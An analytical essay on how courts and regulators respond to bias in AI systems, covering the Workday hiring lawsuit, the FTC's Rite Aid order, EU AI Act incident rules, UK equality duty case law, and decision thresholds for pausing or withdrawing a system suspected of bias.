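Workday sells recruitment software to employers. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the company, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

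US District Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in January 2024. Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Mobley had not alleged enough about what Workday did for its customers to put it in any of these categories.

Mobley's amended complaint alleged that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which would make Workday their agent. The complaint cited a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, as a sign that no person had read his application. In July 2024, Judge Lin let the disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability proceed. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday meant to discriminate.

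Mobley had no data on how other applicants fared. His rejections make it plausible that something in the software disadvantaged him, but they are weak evidence of group bias. If each application had a 3% chance of success, an applicant of any race would have about a 5% chance of 100 rejections in a row. With a 2% chance, it would be about 13%. A plaintiff at this stage doesn't have to rule out such explanations, because the defendant usually holds the records that could do so.

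In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 or over to join. The issue was whether their situations were similar enough to Mobley's for one case to cover them. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. That figure indicates how many people the case might affect, but it doesn't show how many the software treated unfairly.

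On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss a new set of amendments. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their work history.

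Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure to add it. Neither that dismissal nor the other rulings decided whether the software discriminates. Workday says that the claims are false, that it tests its products rigorously and that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Sellers (2026) presents the June ruling as a warning to employers, which is reasonable as far as the risk of being sued. To learn whether Workday's software has a disparate impact, the court would need selection rates from the employers that used it. Pooling and missing data would need the same care as in any other study of hiring records.

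### Federal retreat and state rules

The EEOC supported Mobley's theory of Workday's liability in an April 2024 brief. A year later, President Trump directed federal agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes it funds. In June 2026 it issued an opinion against the federal hiring guidelines, which the EEOC has proposed to rescind.

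None of this repealed the 1991 procedure. It is part of a statute, so only Congress can repeal it, though the Supreme Court could strike it down. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and Justice Department opinions don't bind the courts. The standard for winning is also the same, but evidence is harder to get because a rejected applicant has lost an investigator who worked for free and could demand the employer's records.

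California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since 1 October 2025. Employers must keep the data from those systems for four years. In court, an employer can use careful, recent bias tests in its defence, and an applicant can use the lack of such tests as evidence against it. From 1 January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people about automated technology used for significant decisions, including hiring.

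Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. New York City still requires published bias audits.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to show that intent. The imaginary screener's impact ratio of 0.6 could therefore support a case in Illinois but wouldn't by itself establish a violation of the Texas AI law.

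These state laws also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, another executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws the administration considers harmful. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so employers still have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

### The Rite Aid order

Regulators can also avoid the question of discrimination and ask whether a company took reasonable care. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in December 2023 when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition recklessly. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

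Between 2012 and 2020, hundreds of Rite Aid stores used software to compare customers' faces with a watchlist of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality pictures from security cameras, employees' phones or news stories. When the software reported a match, staff got an alert. For most people on the list, staff were told to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

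The FTC's complaint included injuries to individual customers. Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, describes how an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Her mother missed work because the girl was so upset. In another store, employees called the police on a Black customer after an alert matched the customer to an image that someone later described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

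The complaint also used the system's alerts to show a pattern of errors. According to the FTC, a single image produced more than 900 alerts in one five-day period, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another photograph, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. No one person could have made all those visits, so the FTC could show that many of the alerts were wrong without identifying the customers.

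The evidence on testing was just as damaging. Rite Aid hadn't asked its first vendor whether the software had been tested for accuracy, although the contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid also failed to track false matches or enforce its own rules on image quality. The lack of records made an error rate hard to calculate, but the FTC treated the failure to keep them as part of the offence, so a company that doesn't look for errors can't use the lack of an error rate as a defence.

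The evidence comparing groups was weaker. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. This compares neighbourhoods rather than customers, and other differences between the stores, such as worse photographs, could explain part of the gap.

Rite Aid's choice of stores for face recognition is clearer evidence of unequal exposure. According to the complaint, about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* notes that most of the stores with face recognition were elsewhere, and the complaint puts that share at about 60%. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the technology, so people there would have faced more false accusations even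 if error rates were equal.

Rite Aid settled, and no court ruled on the allegations. The company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them (ABC7, *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*). It also told The Record that it had used facial recognition in only a small group of stores and had stopped before the investigation began.

The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later used any automated biometric security system, it would have to:

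- test the system before use and every year afterwards, in conditions like those in its stores
- check for statistically significant bias by race, ethnicity, sex, age and disability, separately and in combination
- notify people whom it added to the system or acted against, and answer their complaints
- shut the system down if it couldn't control the risks

The requirement to test combinations matters because a system can have a high error rate for Black women and a low one for Black men, as the British police test showed. Rite Aid never had to run these tests because it closed its last stores in 2025. The order still shows what the FTC considered adequate, and Bedoya called it a "baseline" for other companies.

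### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply before any harm occurs. The Act bans a few practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces, without requiring proof that a particular system is biased. Other uses, including CV-sorting software and credit scoring, count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. Organisations using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. This period may be too short for people who learn years later that the system harmed them.

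These duties haven't started yet for most systems that make decisions about people. An amending law postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates that law to July 2026. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The amendments also gave organisations more room to process personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). In the meantime, EU discrimination and data protection law applies. The Dutch regulator imposed its fine over the childcare benefits scandal under data protection law.

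The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, these include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination can therefore be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. Providers of hiring software will probably not have to report before December 2027, because the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems.

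According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It usually has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, and it can send an incomplete report first. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause. Otherwise a quick correction, like the one for the Apple Card, could remove the evidence.

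The threshold for reporting discrimination may be high, even though the standard of causation is low. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025, summarised in A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, limits reportable breaches of rights to significant ones on a large scale. Discriminatory loan approvals are one example. One applicant's unfair rejection would probably not qualify until somebody found similar cases. The Commission describes the reports as an early warning system, but reports of bias would come only after someone had found a pattern.

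Authorities don't have to wait for a report. The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out what happens when a national authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days.
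3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority takes provisional measures to restrict the system, ban it from the national market, or withdraw or recall it.
4. Other EU countries and the Commission normally have three months to object, after which the measure counts as justified.

A complaint or a study could supply the sufficient reason, but the authority must ordinarily find a breach of the Act before it can impose a restriction. After receiving a serious-incident report, the authority also has seven days to take appropriate measures under EU product-safety rules, including withdrawal if the risk is serious enough. An authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights, under the provision reproduced in Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024).

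### Britain's public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies, before they act, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty also covers private organisations when they carry out public functions. It continues for as long as a body uses an AI system, so an assessment at the start may not be enough.

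The leading AI case is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), in which Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's trial of live face recognition in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty by never trying to satisfy itself, through its own checks or independent ones, that the software didn't have an unacceptable bias by race or sex. This overturned the lower court's finding of no breach, which was based partly on the lack of firm evidence that the software was biased.

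An officer testified that he had seen no sign of bias. But the system deleted the faces of people who triggered no alert, so the force didn't know how many people from each group it had scanned. The manufacturer refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but ruled that the police still had to check for bias.

Bridges won without proving that the software was biased or that it had misidentified him. The duty governs only how a public body reaches its decision, so a force that properly investigates a disparity and decides that the benefits justify it may have complied, though it could still lose an ordinary discrimination claim.

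Private companies such as Uber face only ordinary discrimination claims when they aren't carrying out public functions. The claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination occurred, if there were no other explanation. The company must then prove that it didn't discriminate. This helps claimants like Manjang, who have no access to the software.

### The legal routes compared

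| Regime | Trigger | Evidence needed | Available action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate impact in hiring | A charge, then a lawsuit | Plausible facts to proceed. To win, a disparity caused by a practice that isn't job-related, or a better alternative that the employer refuses | Back pay and an order to change the practice |
| US intentional discrimination in hiring | A charge, then a lawsuit | Plausible facts suggesting intent to proceed. To win, proof that intent was more likely than not | The same, plus capped damages for distress and punishment |
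| US unfair practices (FTC) | Complaints, press reports or the agency's own inquiry | Actual or likely substantial injury that consumers can't avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Bans, deletion of data and algorithms, compulsory testing |
| California employment rules | A complaint or lawsuit | Discrimination under state law, with bias testing or its absence as relevant evidence | Compensation and orders to change the practice |
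| EU AI Act, serious incidents | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | A causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one | A report, an investigation by the provider, and measures by the authority within seven days |
| EU AI Act, systems presenting a risk | Sufficient reason to suspect a risk | A breach of the Act, or a continuing risk from a high-risk system that complies | Correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
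| UK public sector equality duty | A public body's decision to use a system | Failure to consider possible discrimination properly, with no need to prove bias or harm | A court declaration or an order overturning the decision |

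## How strong the evidence must be for each kind of action

Courts and regulators usually want more proof before imposing a penalty than before opening an inquiry. We can estimate how much more by comparing the harm of leaving a biased system in use with the harm of restricting one that isn't biased.

### The action threshold

Let *M* be the loss from leaving a biased system in use, and *F* the loss from restricting an unbiased one. If the probability of bias is *p*, the expected loss from doing nothing is *pM*, because that loss occurs only if the system is biased. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

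*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The action threshold is the probability of bias above which restricting a system is expected to do less harm than leaving it in use. If restricting an unbiased system is as bad as leaving a biased one in use, the threshold is 50%. If leaving a biased system in use is nine times as bad as restricting an unbiased one, the threshold is 10%.

Both losses depend on the action taken. Suppose an employer plans to use a hiring screener for another 20 months. If the screener is biased, the applicants it wrongly rejects will lose a total of £1 million over that time. The figures in this example are invented. The employer can open an inquiry, have staff review every rejection, or withdraw the screener for good.

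| Step | Cost (*F*) | Harm prevented if biased | *M* (harm prevented minus cost) | Action threshold | Best choice if the probability of bias is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | £6,000 | £300,000 | £294,000 | 2% | 2% to 38% |
| Review of every rejection | £120,000 | £600,000 | £480,000 | 20% | 38% to 80% |
| Permanent withdrawal | £440,000 | £1,000,000 | £560,000 | 44% | Over 80% |

Each step here costs the same whether or not the screener is biased, so a step is justified once the probability of bias reaches its cost divided by the harm it would prevent if the screener is biased. An inquiry prevents the least harm because it takes time and may miss the bias, but it costs so little that a 2% probability of bias justifies it.

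If the probability of bias is above the threshold for a step, that step is better than doing nothing, but another step may be better still. To choose between steps, we multiply the harm each would prevent if the system is biased by the probability of bias, then subtract the step's cost. At a probability of 50%, the expected net benefit is £144,000 for the inquiry, £180,000 for the reviews and £60,000 for withdrawal. The employer should therefore start the reviews, even though 50% is above the threshold for withdrawal.

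A reversible step needs less evidence because the employer can stop paying for it once the system turns out to be unbiased. If the employer would learn this after five months and end the reviews, a false alarm would cost £30,000 instead of £120,000, and the threshold for starting the reviews would fall from 20% to about 6%.

The tester who found a failure in one randomly chosen case put the probability of bias at 53%, which is enough for the reviews. If the tester had found the same failure by searching 1,000 outputs, the probability would still be about 10%, enough only for an inquiry.

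People don't have to agree on the probability of bias before they act. If one manager puts it at 10% and another at 35%, both should support an inquiry, because an inquiry is justified at either figure. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) recommend checking whether an action is justified across the whole range of values the evidence supports.

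### When another test is worth the wait

Another test is useful only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the employer must either keep the screener or withdraw it, so the threshold is 44%. It can buy a £6,000 test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the screener is biased. A result indicating bias multiplies the odds of bias by four, and a clean result divides them by four.

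The test can change the employer's decision only if the probability of bias beforehand is between about 16% and 76%. If the probability is 95%, a result indicating no bias would lower it only to 83%. The employer would withdraw the screener anyway, so waiting for the test would only prolong the harm. If the probability is 5%, a result indicating bias would raise it only to 17%, and the employer would keep the screener.

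Even then, the gain has to exceed the harm done in the meantime. At 50%, withdrawing the screener immediately has an expected loss of £220,000, because there is an even chance of giving up £440,000 for nothing. If the employer keeps using the screener during a one-month test and then follows the result, the expected loss is about £115,000:

- £56,000 from the chance that the test misses a real bias
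- £42,000 from the chance that the employer withdraws an unbiased screener
- £11,000 from the extra month of harm before the employer withdraws a biased one
- £6,000 for the test

Each further month of waiting adds about £9,000 to the cost, so the test is worth waiting about a year for. If the probability of bias starts at 70%, the same test is worth waiting only about six weeks for, because the screener is more likely to be doing harm in the meantime and the test is less likely to lead to an unbiased screener being kept.

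A regulator also has to decide how much testing it can fairly demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the EU law principle of proportionality to this problem. A required test must be informative enough to be useful, there must be no equally informative test that is less burdensome, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. They suggest starting with cheap tests and requiring costlier ones only if the first results are inconclusive or worrying.

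Mougan and colleagues give the example of testing whether an AI model could help someone find and exploit unknown security flaws. A model that fails an easy version of the test probably can't do the real task, but passing proves little. With simple bias tests, a positive result is the more informative one. Finding a gap by swapping names is evidence of bias, but finding none is a poor reason to stop testing, because the swap doesn't test for bias from rules that look neutral. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for weighing how informative a test is against its burden.

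### Whether scientists should decide when evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists must consider how bad a mistake would be when they accept or reject a hypothesis. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much is enough, and they should require more when a mistake would be worse. For example, we should be more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

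When bias researchers choose a significance level, they affect how likely they are to miss real bias and how likely they are to report bias that doesn't exist. Suppose a hiring tool has a real gap between men and women, 2.5 times as large as the standard error of the audit. At the usual 5% significance level, the audit will miss the gap 29% of the time. At a 1% level, it will miss the gap 53% of the time, but it will be less likely to report a gap where there is none. Douglas (2000) points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that changing the significance level only trades one error for the other, and that reducing both takes a better test, such as one with a larger sample.

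Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a sample suggests that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. Whether the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of these uses. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use the batch.

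A police force looking for a murderer and a shop deciding whom to throw out may use the same face recognition software, but a false match has different consequences for each of them and for the people they stop. A laboratory that declares the software "fair enough" is deciding for both the police and the shop how much bias is acceptable.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 70%, and so still has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was weighty.

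Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists make value judgments long before they have a probability to report. In a study of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless would tend to understate the danger to the public, while calling every one a cancer would tend to impose needless costs on industry. Someone who saw only the final figure could not undo those choices.

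Bias researchers make similar choices when they decide whether an ambiguous reply counts as an insult, or what to do about applicants who didn't state their race. Philosophers still disagree about whether this refutes Jeffrey's argument, but researchers can get much closer to his ideal by publishing results under several reasonable choices. The National Physical Laboratory did this when it gave the error rates of Britain's police software at a range of thresholds. But it also called a system equitable if the variation between groups wasn't statistically significant. That verdict depends on a judgment that a false accusation of bias is worse than a missed one, and readers who see only the verdict won't notice the judgment.

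### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger version in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

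*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, says some scholars want to apply the principle to AI and make those who promote a system show that it is safe. The state reports mostly treated AI as inevitable and barely discussed slowing it down or refusing it.

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle but argues that strong versions forbid every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines protects people from dangerous drugs but also delays drugs that would have saved lives. A ban on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal.

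Dropping biased software can also do harm. If the American hospital that selected patients by predicted cost had dropped its algorithm, some very sick patients of both races might have lost the extra help they received through it. Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give clear guidance partly because people notice new risks more than the benefits they would give up, and because they assume that nature is benign. People who worry about AI can make a similar mistake by assuming that human judgment is a safe default.

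Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle is strongest against automatic bans. For weak versions of the principle, he proposes matching the response to the evidence, with more research if the evidence is weak, public disclosure if it is somewhat stronger, and controls if it is stronger still. Under the action threshold, less burdensome steps likewise come before more burdensome ones.

The objection is less persuasive against putting the burden of proof on the company, because its strength then depends on what the company has to prove. No company could prove that its system has no bias, since even a long run of clean tests leaves some failure rate possible. But a company can test its system and publish the results, usually much more easily than anyone else can, because it has the software and the records.

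Mukundan and colleagues propose a burden of this kind, which they call a validity case. Suppose an employer rejects applicants because a model predicts they will soon leave, and treats that prediction as a sign of laziness. The employer would have to state the claim that the prediction indicates laziness, give evidence for it and say where the evidence applies. Accurate predictions of who leaves would not be enough, because people also leave over bad working conditions. If the evidence did not support the claim, the employer would have to use the model more narrowly, find better evidence, drop the claim or reconsider the decisions it had affected.

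### When the human replacements are more biased

The loss from leaving a biased system in use depends on what would replace it. Suppose a biased screener wrongly denies interviews to 40 of 1,000 capable women, and the recruiters who would replace it would wrongly reject 60. Withdrawing the screener would then harm 20 more women, so *M* is negative, and even certain proof of bias wouldn't justify going back to the recruiters on these grounds. But if a corrected version of the screener would wrongly reject only ten, the employer should switch to that.

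A company that defends its software by pointing to human prejudice should also have to show that it has considered fixing the software. The makers of the American health care algorithm had that option, since predicting a mix of health and cost removed most of the disparity.

The firm should also have evidence about its recruiters. The experiments with names can't show whether a particular firm's recruiters are more biased than its software, because the employers and the models judged different applications. The firm could find out by giving its recruiters and its software the same applications, with names assigned at random.

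Two systems with the same average bias can do different amounts of harm. An applicant rejected by one recruiter may find another with different prejudices, but software from one vendor can reject the same person at many employers. However, a company can correct and retest its software much more easily than it can retrain hundreds of recruiters.

Mukundan and colleagues note that interviews and work samples need validation just as an AI score does. They also argue that a system's benefits count only as far as the evidence supports its conclusions. Police lost leads when they raised the threshold for Britain's police database, and by this reasoning those leads count towards *F* only if the software had found the right person.

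### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Several prominent people have argued that governments should wait for better evidence before regulating AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". His claim is hard to reconcile with the case of the American health care algorithm, whose manufacturer confirmed the racial disparity.

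Casper and colleagues reply that evidence is often lacking because nobody has to produce it. Companies disclose what suits them, and researchers study what is easy to measure. A language model's insults to a group are fairly easy to spot, but its subtler associations are much harder. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what companies may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, an ingredient ban is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a reporting rule sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports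 and whistleblower protection.

Casper and colleagues mainly criticise a 2024 article by 17 researchers, which argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A highly committal policy has a large *F*, so its action threshold should be high, and Casper and colleagues accept that costly restrictions may have to wait. They also criticise the article for not disclosing that five of its authors had company ties. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

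In lawsuits over AI, a high standard of evidence at the first stage can stop evidence from ever appearing. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), these claims often fail before trial because the person suing needs evidence to get access to the company's records, but the evidence is in those records.

The main disagreement is over whether process rules are as light a burden as their supporters think. Casper and colleagues answer that the biggest AI developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures on their list. This is less reassuring for a small employer that would have to pay for an independent assessment of its hiring software. Critics also worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues respond that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, and that evidence-based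 policy is supposed to work that way.

A process rule can also fail to produce useful evidence. When researchers looked for New York City's hiring audits, for example, they found few, and most of those left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. A government that wants evidence from such a rule has to specify which data companies must collect and then enforce the rule.

Supporters of evidence-based policy have since called for rules that generate evidence, such as testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers, which is close to Casper and colleagues' position. Mougan and colleagues object that calling for more evidence doesn't establish how much testing a regulator can justify requiring.

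### Where the formula falls short

The formula adds up losses as if they all fell on one person, but the employer pays for an inquiry while the applicants suffer the bias. Suppose that lawsuits and bad publicity would cost the employer only a tenth of what applicants lose. The £6,000 inquiry would then save the employer at most £30,000, so its threshold would rise from 2% to 20%. Reviewing rejections would cost £120,000 and save it at most £60,000, so an employer that cared only about money would never start the reviews, even if it were certain the screener was biased. This is a strong argument for letting someone other than the employer decide, or for making the employer pay for the harm.

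Another problem is that a right not to suffer discrimination has no obvious price. Most people would deny that an employer may turn someone down for being Black if it saves enough money. But treating the harm as infinitely bad would lower the threshold to zero, so the slightest suspicion would rule out every system, and every human recruiter too. A better approach is to require the employer to stop proven discrimination whatever it costs, and to use the formula only while there is real doubt about whether discrimination is happening.

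Anyone who sets a threshold for action implicitly decides how bad it is to miss real bias compared with acting when there is none. A regulator that suspends systems once the probability of bias reaches 5% treats it as 19 times worse to leave a biased system running than to suspend an unbiased one, and it should be willing to defend that ratio.

The formula also treats bias as either present or absent, when it can be slight or severe. To allow for this, we can multiply each possible amount of harm by its probability and add the results. If there is a 30% chance of a slight bias that costs applicants £100,000 and a 10% chance of a severe one that costs them £2 million, the expected harm is £230,000. Most of that comes from the severe bias, even though it is less likely, so asking only whether the system is "probably biased" would overlook most of the expected harm.

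Even a slight bias can affect a lot of people. If ten million members of the disadvantaged group apply, a gap of half a percentage point means 50,000 lost opportunities. An audit of real decisions would need roughly 157,000 people from each group to reliably detect a gap that small in a system that accepts about half of its applicants. Douglas describes the same problem in the dioxin study. It used 50 rats at each dose, so it couldn't have detected a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions.

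A larger number of decisions doesn't necessarily make withdrawal easier to justify. If the employer's screener handled ten times as many applicants, a bias would do ten times as much harm, but withdrawing an unbiased screener would also waste ten times as much, so the threshold for withdrawal would still be 44%. The inquiry would cost about the same, so its threshold would fall from 2% to 0.2%. Systems that make millions of decisions are therefore worth investigating on very slight suspicion.

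## Whether one serious error justifies intervention before wider testing

It can take months to measure a bias, and the system may go on making decisions in the meantime. If it has already made one serious error, the argument for acting immediately has four premises:

1. The error is real, and the system produced it.
2. The system will probably repeat it in similar cases.
3. The harm is grave or hard to undo.
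4. An interim measure, which is a reversible restriction such as a pause or compulsory human review, costs less than the harm we would expect during testing.

If all four premises are true, whoever controls the system should restrict it now, while testing it further. None of the premises involves a group, so the argument can also justify restricting a system that treats everyone equally badly.

### Objections to the premises

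British police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after face-search software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). Officers may be at fault for not checking the software's suggestion, but they will still be using the same software next week. If they are skipping checks, the best interim measure may be to require a second check rather than switch the software off. Officers' misuse is a good objection to intervening only when the software made no mistake, which may be what happened in the case of Angela Lipps, the grandmother jailed over bank frauds in Fargo.

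One objection to the second premise is that the error was a fluke, since any system that makes enough decisions will eventually make a terrible one. How soon it makes another depends on its failure rate and how many decisions it makes each week. Suppose a system fails once in a million decisions and testing takes eight weeks. If it makes 10,000 decisions a week, it has about an 8% chance of failing again before testing ends. If it makes a million a week, we would expect eight more failures in that time.

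One failure is weak evidence of how often a system fails. Even if someone checks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds one failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. But an unchanged program that always handles the same input in the same way will fail again whenever that input comes up, whereas a person who makes a bad decision may learn from it.

People can also mistake severity for frequency, because a shocking error feels common and a dull one feels rare. Suppose one system makes a £500,000 error in every million decisions, and another makes a £10 error in every ten. The first costs an average of 50p per decision and the second costs £1, although only the first will make the news. These averages don't show whether the harm can be undone. A £10 loss can be repaid, but six months in jail can't be given back, so the third premise covers how hard the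 harm is to undo as well as how large it is.

Critics of the fourth premise say that a pause takes a useful service away from people who never complained. Pausing a benefits system could leave families without money, which would be worse than many of the errors the pause might prevent. This objection is often a good reason to choose a narrower measure, such as having staff review refusals while approvals go through automatically. It supports doing nothing only if every available measure would do more harm than the error.

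The last objection is that companies act on the errors that embarrass them, so testers can spend a month on a viral screenshot instead of on a hiring tool whose rejected applicants don't know it exists. I take this objection more seriously than the others because it remains true even when all four premises hold. The premises help a little, since they don't justify pausing a system over a famous but trivial error. A company also needs to reserve some testing for systems that nobody has complained about.

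### The pause calculation

As before, *p* is the probability that a system is biased. Let *h* be the weekly harm avoided by pausing a biased system, after subtracting the value of the service lost, and let *c* be the weekly loss from pausing an unbiased one. Applied one week at a time, the general action threshold justifies a pause when

*h* / *c* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The table uses the probabilities from the earlier example of a tester who started with a 10% suspicion.

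| Evidence | Probability of bias | *h*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, found by searching 1,000 outputs | 10% | 9 |
| One failure, found by searching 20 outputs | 35% | 1.9 |
| One failure in one randomly chosen case | 53% | 0.9 |
| Two failures in two randomly chosen cases | 92% | 0.09 |

If a system fails on one randomly chosen case, pausing it is justified even if wrongly pausing it would do slightly more harm than wrongly leaving it on.

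The length of the test doesn't appear in the formula because a longer pause increases *h* and *c* in the same proportion. But stopping and restarting a system usually has a fixed cost too. Suppose *p* is 50%, *h* is £8,000 a week and *c* is £4,000 a week, so that a pause gains £2,000 a week on average. If the fixed cost is £10,000, a pause is worthwhile only if the test takes more than five weeks. A company can therefore reasonably keep the system running if it expects results within days, but has a weaker case for doing so if they will take until next year.

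### Google Photos and the "gorillas" label

In June 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné tweeted a screenshot in which Google's new Photos app labelled him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google's first fix didn't work, so the company stopped giving any photo that label, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015). Alciné said the app did this only with his photos of that friend. Google therefore acted on several pictures of the same two people in one user's collection, which is close to acting on a single error.

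The decision was easy because comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult, and very few users need software to find their gorilla photos. With *h* so much larger than *c*, even a small chance of a repeat justified removing the label. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, made this argument in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). She supported removing the label "at least for a while".

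The screenshot didn't establish that race had caused the error. Android Authority reports that the Google engineer who replied to Alciné said the software had earlier tagged people of all races as dogs. A month before, Flickr's new tagging software had identified both a Black man and a white woman as apes. Better evidence about race came later, when two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it before launch. Their explanation is credible, but it isn't a measurement of how error rates differed by race.

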